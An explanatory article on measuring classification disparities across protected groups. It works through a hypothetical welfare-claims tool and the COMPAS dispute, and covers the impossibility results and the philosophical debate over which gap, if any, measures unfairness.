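# Classification Disparity Measures: Comparing Error Rates and Predictive Values Across Protected Groups

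## The measures and how to compute them

Classification disparity measures are statistics that compare how often a yes-or-no decision system is right and wrong about people in different groups. These are usually groups protected by discrimination law. For the United States, the chapter *Classification* in the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the protected categories. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use such systems. Typically, a program gives each person a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. Some decisions are wrong, and a single accuracy figure for the whole population does not show whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group than another.

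An audit needs three facts about each person: the system's decision (Ŷ), the true outcome that the decision is meant to predict (Y), and the person's protected group. It does not require knowledge of the system's inner workings. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of these three facts. They point out that outsiders often have no other information, because the scoring formula and its training data are secret.

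As a running example, suppose a welfare agency uses a tool to select benefit claims for manual review. Ŷ = 1 means that the tool flags the claim, and Y = 1 means that the claim actually contains an error. "Positive" only means "equal to 1", and in this example a positive decision is bad for the claimant.

Combining the decision with the true outcome gives four possible results, which the auditor counts separately for each group. In the example, the agency has 1,000 claims from each group, with errors in 200 from group A and 400 from group B.

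| Result | Decision and true outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | Flagged, has an error | 150 | 300 |
| False positive (FP) | Flagged, has no error | 100 | 200 |
| False negative (FN) | Not flagged, has an error | 50 | 100 |
| True negative (TN) | Not flagged, has no error | 700 | 400 |

All the measures are fractions calculated from these counts. A gap is group B's value minus group A's, in percentage points, so a positive gap means group B has the higher value.

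| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 25% | 50% | +25 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12.5% | 33.3% | +20.8 |
| True negative rate | TN / (FP + TN) | 87.5% | 66.7% | −20.8 |
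| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 93.3% | 80% | −13.3 |
| False omission rate | FN / (TN + FN) | 6.7% | 20% | +13.3 |

The false positive rate is the share of claims without errors that the tool flagged. In group A, the tool flagged 100 of 800 such claims, or 12.5%. In group B, it flagged 200 of 600, or 33.3%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged claims that have errors. This is 150 of 250 in group A and 300 of 500 in group B, or 60% in both.

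Starting with the true positive rate, the rows form pairs that add up to 100%. The gaps within a pair are equal in size and opposite in sign, so an audit needs to report only one of them. Overall accuracy is 85% in group A and 70% in group B, but it doesn't distinguish missed errors from needless reviews. In this example, the only error rate that differs between the groups is the false positive rate. The tool catches the same share of errors in both groups but flags claimants who made no error far more often in group B.

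### What each rate conditions on

The denominators are the main thing to watch. *Classification* presents each rate as the probability of an event given a condition, which makes clear what to divide by.

Error rates condition on the true outcome. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of claims without an error that the tool flagged. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of claims with an error that it flagged. Predictive values condition on the tool's decision. The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of flagged claims that had an error, and the negative predictive value, P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0), is the share of unflagged claims that did not. The textbook gets from the error rates to the predictive values by swapping event and condition. The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1), conditions on neither the outcome nor the decision, and an auditor can compute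 it without knowing any true outcomes.

Everyday language makes it easy to confuse the false discovery rate with the false positive rate. In the example, "40% of the flags are false" states the false discovery rate, which is the same in both groups. A claimant who filled in the form correctly would care about the false positive rate, the chance of being reviewed anyway, which is 33.3% in group B and 12.5% in group A.

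The best-known dispute in the field was about this difference. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) recounts that the tool's positive predictive values were equal across races, but that it wrongly rated Black defendants "high risk" twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants "low risk" twice as often as Black defendants. Both findings were correct. The same paper suggests that predictive values tend to matter more to the decision-maker, who has to act on the output, and error rates more to the people who apply.

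Selection rates mix several things together. Within each group,

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

For group B that is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.5. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) subtracts one group's equation from the other's and separates the selection rate gap into three parts: one from the true positive rate gap, one from the false positive rate gap and one from the difference in base rates. With group B's base rate as the weight on the two error-rate gaps, the calculation for the benefit claims runs:

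- true positive rate gap: 0.4 × 0 = 0
- false positive rate gap: 0.6 × 20.8 = 12.5 points
- base rates: (0.4 − 0.2) × (75 − 12.5) = 12.5 points

So half of the 25-point selection rate gap comes from false positives and half from the higher base rate of errors in group B's claims. The split depends partly on the choice of weight. With group A's base rate as the weight, false positives account for 16.7 points and the difference in base rates for 8.3. With either weight, an auditor cannot recover the error rates from the selection rate gap alone.

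### The names of the criteria

Researchers have named the conditions under which particular gaps are zero. Hardt and colleagues introduced two of the most common. *Equalized odds* requires the decision to be statistically independent of the group, given the true outcome. With two outcomes and two possible decisions, this means equal true positive rates and false positive rates across groups. *Equal opportunity* is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), for example, *predictive parity* means equal positive predictive values. *Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, means equal selection rates.

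Hardt and colleagues preferred equalized odds to demographic parity partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. A flawless version of the claims tool would flag exactly the 200 faulty claims in group A and the 400 in group B. Its error-rate gaps would be zero, but its selection rate gap would be 20 points, so it would violate demographic parity.

The actual tool satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalized odds and demographic parity. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first two even though claimants in group B with error-free forms faced review at 2.7 times the rate of those in group A. Predictive parity, as defined here, also excludes negative predictive value, which differs by 13.3 points between the groups. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ,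 so one cannot simply require all of them.

These measures have many synonyms, some of them confusing. Chouldechova calls equality of the error rates "error rate balance". *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists "conditional procedure accuracy equality" and "disparate mistreatment" as other names for equalized odds. It uses "predictive equality", a term easily confused with "predictive parity", for equal false positive rates alone. But Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, use "disparate mistreatment" for a squared covariance between group membership and the model's output, which does not involve the true outcome.

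The same abbreviation can also mean different things in different papers. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, PPR is the positive-prediction rate, another name for the selection rate, which is 25% and 50% in the example. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit toolkit in which PPR is the share of all flagged people who belong to a given group, which would be 33.3% and 66.7%. When groups differ in size, the group with the higher selection rate can make up the smaller share of flagged people.

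### One name, several formulas

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to each be equal across groups. An auditor who wants a single number for how far a system falls short has to combine the gaps in the two rates, and researchers have not agreed on how to do this.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, report the larger of the two absolute gaps. *BiasGuard* (2025) uses half their sum, while Tanji and colleagues use the full sum. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) gives both the larger gap and the sum, and also reports the root mean square of the two gaps, with a warning that this is a different aggregation. Guo, Xia and Shi (2025), in *FairLRF*, print a formula that, for each class, adds the signed gaps and then takes the absolute value of the sum. AIF360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, has separate functions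 for the larger gap, the average of the absolute gaps and the average of the signed gaps.

The next table applies these formulas to the claims tool and to a worse one. The worse tool is identical except that it catches only 220 of group B's 400 faulty claims, so its true positive rate gap is −20 points.

| Way of combining the gaps | Claims tool (0 and +20.8) | Worse tool (−20 and +20.8) |
|---|---|---|
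| Larger absolute gap | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 20.8 | 40.8 |
| Average of absolute gaps | 10.4 | 20.4 |
| Root mean square | 14.7 | 20.4 |
| Average of signed gaps | +10.4 | +0.4 |
| Absolute value of the signed sum, one class | 20.8 | 0.8 |

The larger absolute gap does not show that the second tool is worse. The two signed versions are more dangerous because the second tool's gaps have opposite signs and cancel, making it look nearly perfect. AIF360's documentation states that a value of 0 on its signed average "indicates equality of odds", but this is wrong when the gaps are equal and opposite. When Fairlearn's developers discussed adding such an average to their open-source Python library, one of them disliked that a very low false positive rate could "make up" for a very high false negative rate, and recommended computing the two separately.

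Published scores can be hard to interpret for the same reason. On a set of skin-disease photographs, Guo and colleagues report that their unmodified model has an equal opportunity score, based on true positive rates alone, of 0.281 and an equalized odds score of 0.141. Neither the larger-gap formula nor the plain sum could produce 0.141, since both would give at least 0.281. After two kinds of compression, the pairs of scores are 0.264 and 0.132, then 0.256 and 0.128. In all three pairs, the second score is half the first, to within rounding. An average of the two gaps would give that pattern if the false positive gaps were close to zero, whereas the printed formula would give it only by coincidence. Perhaps the code averages where the formula adds, but readers can't confirm this from the scores alone.

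With more than two groups, there is also a choice of how to combine the gaps. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) takes the largest absolute gap over every pair of groups and both true outcomes. Fairlearn finds the spread of each rate (its largest value minus its smallest) and by default returns the greater of the two spreads, which gives the same result. Tanji and colleagues add the two spreads. Fairlearn's user guide, *Common fairness metrics*, gives an example with eighteen records and three groups where the score is 1.0, the worst possible. The true positive rates are 50%, 60% and 40%, a spread of 0.2. The false positive rates are 100%, 0% and 67%, a spread of 1.0, but the group at 0% has just one record with a true outcome of 0. On the same data, the library's averaging option would return 0.6 and the sum of spreads would be 1.2, but you can't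 tell from any of these numbers which group fares worst.

An audit report therefore has to state its formula. Ideally, it should also give the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap separately, with their signs, and state which group's rate was subtracted from the other's.

It should also state whether it compares rates by subtraction or by division. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) examines how the two forms are related. Aequitas divides each group's rate by that of a reference group and, in one setting, accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, a band modelled on the four-fifths rule of US employment law. When rates are small, a small difference can give a large ratio. In an audit of a model that predicted reoffending in a large US city, Saleiro and colleagues found false omission rates of 5.6%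 for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6 and a difference of 2.1 percentage points. Ratios also depend on which of two complementary rates the auditor picks. The claims tool has a false positive rate ratio of 2.67, but its true negative rate ratio is 0.76, or 1.31 when inverted. The absolute difference is 20.8 percentage points for both rates.

### When a positive decision is a benefit

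A flag on a benefit claim is a positive prediction that burdens the claimant. In much of the literature, a positive prediction benefits the person instead. Hardt and colleagues treat Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, so Ŷ = 1 is the decision to lend. AIF360 builds this convention into its software by treating the label the user marks as favorable as the positive, and it calculates a gap as the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's.

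In lending, refusing a creditworthy applicant is a false negative that wrongs the applicant, so a *negative* true positive rate gap means that group B is worse off. A positive false positive rate gap means that the lender approves a larger share of group B's eventual defaulters. Some would count this as leniency, though a loan that someone cannot repay may not help them. With benefit claims, reviewing a correct form is a false positive that wrongs the claimant, so a *positive* false positive rate gap means that group B is worse off.

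The same audit data can pass or fail a named criterion depending on how an analyst codes the columns. If the analyst loads the claims into AIF360 and reasonably marks "no error" and "not flagged" as the favorable labels, true positives swap with true negatives, and false positives swap with false negatives.

| Gap (B minus A) | Flag coded as 1 | No flag coded as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | +25 | −25 |
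| True positive rate | 0 | −20.8 |
| False positive rate | +20.8 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 0 | −13.3 |
| Negative predictive value | −13.3 | 0 |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity exactly under the first coding but fails both under the second, even though the claims and decisions are the same. Equalized odds gives the same result under either coding because it covers both error rates. The summaries built from absolute gaps also keep their values.

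Whether a positive decision helps or hurts someone depends on the action that follows, so a label such as "high risk" can mislead. Saleiro and colleagues contrast housing assistance, which helps the people selected, with housing inspections, which may end in fines. They advise auditors to look at false positive and false discovery rates when the intervention could hurt people, and at false negative and false omission rates when it mostly helps them. In their reoffending project, the city meant to offer preventive support to the 150 people with the highest predicted risk. A "high risk" rating therefore brought help, and the harmful mistake was to leave someone off the list.

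## Choosing which gap to measure

The claims tool has no gap in positive predictive value but a 20.8-point gap in false positive rates, so an auditor could conclude that it treats the groups equally or unequally, depending on the measure. Most of the arguments about which measure to prefer grew out of the 2016 dispute over COMPAS.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage.

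In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters describe matching scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, which failed in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, though an arrest is a flawed stand-in for a crime, and left out traffic tickets and missed court hearings. They treated scores above 4 as predictions of reoffending because scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low" and Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. For the error rates, they dropped everyone with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

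| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate (score above 4) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 65.0% | 71.2% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a medium or high score. The gap also appeared when the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to get a false "high risk" rating.

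Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. As Hellman (2020) summarizes the company's position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a Black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's own table roughly supports this, with positive predictive values of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Black defendants with high scores reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with high scores, which runs against the idea that a high score exaggerated Black defendants' risk. Northpointe also complained that one of ProPublica's models understated the tool's accuracy. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that this model included people with shorter follow-up to use the most complete data possible.

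Chouldechova reanalysed the Broward County data and found support for both sides. The scores were approximately *calibrated*: people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Positive predictive values were similar at every cut-off from 4 up. But the error rates differed across the whole range of cut-offs, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics thought more suitable than 4. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data sets.

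### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system correctly marks N × p × TPR of them positive, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, then each correct positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 60%, for instance, there are 40 false flags for every 60 correct ones, or two-thirds of a false flag for each correct one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people whose true outcome is 0 gives the false positive rate:

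FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

This holds for any group and any system that makes at least one correct positive decision. For the benefit claims it gives:

- group A: (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.75 = 12.5%
- group B: (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.75 = 33.3%

Only the first factor, the odds that a claim contains an error, differs between the groups. These odds are 1 to 4 in group A and 2 to 3 in group B. Group B's odds are 2.67 times as high, and so is its false positive rate. Any tool with a PPV of 60% and a true positive rate of 75% in both groups would produce these same false positive rates on these claims, however it worked.

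Suppose the agency wants to lower group B's false positive rate to 12.5%. It could keep catching 75% of the group's faulty claims, but the PPV would have to rise to 80%, which would require better information about those claims than the tool now has. Or it could hold the PPV at 60%. The group's true positive rate would then fall to 28%, and the agency would find about 112 of the 400 faulty claims instead of 300.

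The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If the tool's PPV and true positive rate for white defendants had matched those for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27.5%, which is 17 points below the Black rate. The actual gap was 21 points. Using the white defendants' values for both groups gives a gap of 15 points. So most of the disparity that ProPublica found would have remained even if PPV and the true positive rate had been equal across the two groups.

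Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among people in a group with a score of, say, 30%, the true outcome is 1 for 30%.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people whose true outcome is 1 have the same average score in every group.
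- *Balance for the negative class*: the same holds for people whose true outcome is 0.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If x is the average score of people with a true outcome of 1 and y is the average score of people with a true outcome of 0, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y. With perfect prediction, x is 1 and y is 0, and the equation is true for every base rate. With any other x and y, only one value of p satisfies it, so two groups with the same x and y must have the same base rate.

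With yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova's result has exceptions beyond the two that writers often give, equal base rates and perfect prediction. A tool that never flags a correct claim has a false positive rate of 0 and a PPV of 100% in both groups. It could miss half the errors in each group, which is far from perfect prediction, and still satisfy all three of her equalities. In practice, few systems make no false positives.

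An auditor facing unequal base rates and an imperfect system therefore has to say which gap matters most. Some critics think this gives the mathematics too much weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Green and Hu, who wrote in 2018 that calling such a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Their complaint leaves open whether any of these statistics measures fairness well, and the most influential attack on error rates comes from people who think error rates don't.

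### The infra-marginality objection

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that if risk is distributed differently across groups, we should expect unequal error rates from a system that estimates everyone's risk correctly. They call this the problem of *infra-marginality* and trace it to Ayres (2002) and to Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017).

A simpler example has 1,000 benefit claims from each group. Every claim has either a 10% or a 60% chance of containing an error, and the tool assigns each claim the correct probability. The agency flags all the 60% claims and none of the 10% claims.

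| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims at 10% risk, not flagged | 700 | 400 |
| Claims at 60% risk, flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Claims with an error | 250 | 400 |
| Correct claims flagged | 120 of 750 | 240 of 600 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% | 90% |

The agency has one rule, applies it to everyone, and works from accurate risks. Even so, a correct claim from group B is 2.5 times as likely to end up in review. The whole difference comes from how many claims each group has at each risk level. (The example also illustrates the theorem above. The scores are calibrated, but the average score of a correct claim is 18% in group A and 30% in group B.)

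A marginal claim is one right at the cut-off. On this view, a fair agency requires the same level of risk in both groups before it opens a review, which can be checked by comparing marginal claims across the groups. The false positive rate instead averages over all correct claims, including those nowhere near the cut-off, so it also reflects differences between the groups that have nothing to do with where the agency drew the line.

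Forcing the false positive rates to match has drawbacks. To lower group B's rate to 16%, the agency would have to leave 360 of that group's 600 high-risk claims unreviewed while still reviewing every high-risk claim from group A. Or it could raise group A's rate to 40% by also reviewing 200 of that group's low-risk claims, 180 of which are correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect that forcing rates to match will generally mean treating low-risk people in one group as high-risk, or high-risk people in another as low-risk, which can harm members of every group.

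They recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if that helps, and then applying one threshold to everyone. The threshold depends on how harmful each mistake is. If a needless review does harm c and a missed error does harm m, a review is worthwhile when the risk is above c/(c + m). That threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 25% if missing an error is three times as bad. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) is a later and much longer treatment. It shows that the usual formal fairness constraints typically lead to "Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that some other policy would do better on at least one of the decision-maker's goals and no worse on the rest.

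The objection establishes that a gap in false positive rates does not prove a double standard. But it takes the risk levels as given, and they depend on what the designer put into the tool. A "60% claim" is one that resembles other claims of which 60% had errors, and the resemblance depends on which features the tool records.

Suppose one more feature, such as whether an employer has confirmed the claimant's wages, would split group B's 600 high-risk claims into 300 with a 90% risk and 300 with a 30% risk. With a threshold of 50%, the agency would flag only the first 300, of which 30 are correct. Group B's false positive rate would drop from 40% to 5%, well below group A's 16%. The agency would catch fewer of group B's errors (270 rather than 360) but would spare 210 honest claimants a review. Since the rate would drop without any change in claimants' conduct, the original 40% partly reflects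 the tool's limited information about honest people in group B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar argument against calibration. A bank that wanted to avoid minority borrowers could base its scores on neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If people within each neighbourhood default at similar rates regardless of race, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy applicants from minority areas. Similarly, if the benefits agency's two groups lived in separate districts and its tool used only the district, every group A claim would score 25% and every group B claim 40%. Both scores would be correct on average, but with a cut-off at 30%, the agency would review all of group B's claims and none of group A's.

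*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) gives mathematical support to the idea that better information reduces infra-marginality. It proves that, on well-behaved data and within a margin of error, more accurate classifiers have less infra-marginality, and that this holds for each group separately. An inaccurate classifier necessarily has some. A designer who answers a complaint about false positives by pointing to infra-marginality can therefore expect to be asked whether the tool could have been more accurate for that group.

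Other replies are that the outcomes the tool learned from may be biased, in which case its risk estimates are wrong, and that the same feature may predict differently in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept both points. They also accept that a single threshold may be wrong where decisions have wide side effects, as when lending changes the long-run distribution of wealth. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more fundamentally that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from profit maximization and so build in the decision-maker's interests. He would rather have researchers study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups. This disagreement affects how the formula c/(c + m) is applied, because somebody has to decide what counts as a cost and to whom. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*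 (2026) examines how infra-marginality affects ordinary people's judgements of fairness.

### Do any of the gaps measure unfairness?

Philosophers and lawyers have asked the same question without assuming a single threshold. Hellman, a law professor, starts with what each measure is for. She argues that predictive values bear on what to believe about a person, while fairness is mostly about what to do. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but a missed case would be fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that a man threw a punch, which is enough to hold him liable in a civil case but not to convict him of a crime. In both examples, the belief stays the same while the right action depends on the consequences of being wrong.

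On this account, equal predictive values are useful because they let a doctor or a judge trust a result to the same degree without knowing the person's group. But they reveal little about who suffers from the mistakes. In Hellman's hypothetical medical test, a positive result is correct 75% of the time for Greens and 76% of the time for Blues, yet the test finds 91% of the sick Greens and only 42% of the sick Blues.

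She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups. Every cut-off reflects a judgement about how many mistakes of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other kind. The jurist William Blackstone, for example, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied that ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would plainly be discriminating. In ProPublica's data, the ratio of error rates is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks like the same double standard.

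Hellman says that this appearance is misleading. In the two-risk example, applying the same rule to everyone gives ratios of 0.57 in group A and 4 in group B because group B has more high-risk claims. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The data may be biased, or they may be accurate and still carry a past wrong forward. Her example of the latter, which she calls *compounding injustice*, is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because prisoners with that history reoffend more often.

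These are good reasons to investigate, but it is less clear that they favour the ratio. A difference in base rates would raise both suspicions before anyone had computed an error rate. The error rates also show how large the burden is and who carries it, and the ratio can hide much of this. A tool with error rates of 10% and 20% in one group and 30% and 60% in the other has the same ratio in both, although both error rates are three times as high in the second group. An auditor who takes Hellman's argument seriously would do better to report both error rates.

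Hellman's argument about whose interests belong in the comparison is stronger. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that an assessment of a crime-prediction tool should count its effects on a racial minority as a whole, including the people it protects from crime. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives many well-prepared men a low grade. Those grades help unprepared men who never took the exam by reducing competition for jobs, but it would be odd to say that this makes the exam fair to the men who took it. If she is right, an agency cannot excuse needless reviews of honest group B claimants by pointing to benefits for other members of group B.

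Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Equalizing them generally requires a different threshold for each group, so people with the same risk get different treatment. A group's false positive rate is also an average over honest claimants with quite different claims, so it need not be any individual's chance of a review. In the two-risk example, the rate is 40% in group B and 16% in group A, but in both groups every claim at 60% risk is reviewed and no claim at 10% risk is.

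The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Long's alternative, in which fairness means giving the risk and harm of an error equal weight for each group. A group that mistakes harm more should have its own threshold. If a needless review and a missed error are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a review does twice as much harm to people in group B, perhaps because they have no savings to live on while payments stop, their threshold rises to 67%. The agency would then flag none of group B's claims, and the false positive rates would be 16% and 0%. Equal concern for the two groups can thus reverse a gap without closing it, and equal rates are not evidence that the agency has shown equal concern.

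Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further. He lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature and argues that none is necessary for fairness, with the possible exception of calibration within groups. His argument uses a made-up case in which nobody could suspect bias. Each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A happens to have 12 coins labelled 75% and 8 labelled 12.5%. Room B has 10 labelled 60% and 10 labelled 40%. If the coins land exactly in line with their labels, the results are:

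| Measure (positive = heads) | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |

No algorithm could be expected to predict these coins better, and this one doesn't use the room in its predictions. But every measure in the table except the base rate differs between the rooms, because the people in room A have coins that are easier to predict. Since the base rates are equal, unequal base rates cannot be the only source of such gaps.

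The argument is logically hard to resist, because a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it. The argument rules out equal positive predictive values as a requirement, along with equal error rates, so it does not support answering a false positive gap by pointing to equal predictive values, as Northpointe did. It does not rule out calibration, but checking calibration properly requires the scores, and an outside auditor may have only the yes-or-no decisions. Hedden also doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness, and the district-based tool above is a reason to agree with him.

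He concedes that race, unlike a room, influences people's features and behavior, and that real groups with equal base rates probably have fairly similar spreads of risk. He also allows that a gap may be *prima facie* evidence of unfairness, with a strength that depends on the background population. That puts him closer to Hellman than the titles and abstracts suggest, since both think a gap can be evidence of unfairness but is not conclusive.

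Several published answers deny that a case about coins carries over to people. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Each coin is labelled with its own chance, but the 60% given to a claimant in the claims example comes from how other people's claims turned out. Grant (2023), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes a consequence of this that he calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood has trouble proving that she is reliable. Lazar and Stone (2023) draw on similar concerns to argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable harm to predictions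 about others. An auditor who finds a gap could apply this standard by asking what better model was available.

Hu (2025) challenges calibration, pointing out that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every other group those people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. A score calibrated for some groups can therefore mean different things for others. Eva (2022) proposes a different test, "base rate tracking", which requires differences between groups' average scores to mirror the differences in their base rates. The encyclopedia questions whether fairness always requires this. Airports scan everyone's bags even though some travellers are less likely to carry something forbidden, and most people think that is fair. Babic and Johnson King (2025) return to the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which they treat as *prima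 facie* evidence of whether the people responsible care equally about both groups. The objections to Hellman's ratio also apply to theirs.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to resolve the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds by testing whether both hold for matched people, who are alike in everything relevant except the protected trait. Similarly, in the two-risk example, both gaps vanish if the auditor matches each claim from group A with one from group B at the same risk. The difficulty is in the matching. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) give the example of a tool that favours applicants who studied mathematics. If people steer men towards mathematics and women away from it, the degree is partly a result of sex, and comparing only men and women with the same degree removes some of the disparity the auditor was looking for.

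(Anyone who reads further in this debate should check the definitions. The encyclopedia's entry, for one, defines the false positive rate as the share of positive *predictions* that are wrong. That is the false discovery rate.)

A principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari clarifies what the two camps disagree about. They hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. Applying this to the benefit claims depends on what justifies a review. If the justification is an actual error in the claim, honest claimants are all alike in the relevant respect and should have equal prospects, which requires equal false positive rates. If it is a high risk of error, given what the agency could reasonably know, then the claims to compare are those with the same risk,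 and a single threshold is fair. The second answer seems right as a guide for the official, who has to decide without seeing the true outcome. The first is more compelling for the people who bear the burden, and an audit after the fact is partly for their benefit.

### Matching the measure to the person harmed

An auditor can start by identifying the people whom a mistake hurts, then choose the rate that counts them. Who is hurt depends on whether a positive decision brings a burden or help, and a risk score can bring either. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts have a risk score meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score may work as a benefit.

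| What a positive decision brings | Person whom a mistake harms | Gap to report first |
|---|---|---|
| A burden, such as detention or an intrusive review | Someone with Y = 0 whom the system marks positive | False positive rate |
| Help, such as treatment or support (Y = 1 means need) | Someone with Y = 1 whom the system misses | True positive rate |
| A loan or a job (Y = 1 means repaying or doing well) | A good applicant whom the system rejects | True positive rate |
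| Information for an official who does not know the person's group | Someone whose result is less reliable than the official thinks | Predictive values, or calibration if scores are available |
| A benefit that society wants to spread across groups, whatever the predicted outcome | Someone in a group that receives too little of it | Selection rate |

The selection rate belongs in the table despite its poor reputation among theorists. Chouldechova finds it well suited to employment and admissions, where institutions may want or be legally required to select the same proportion of each group, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

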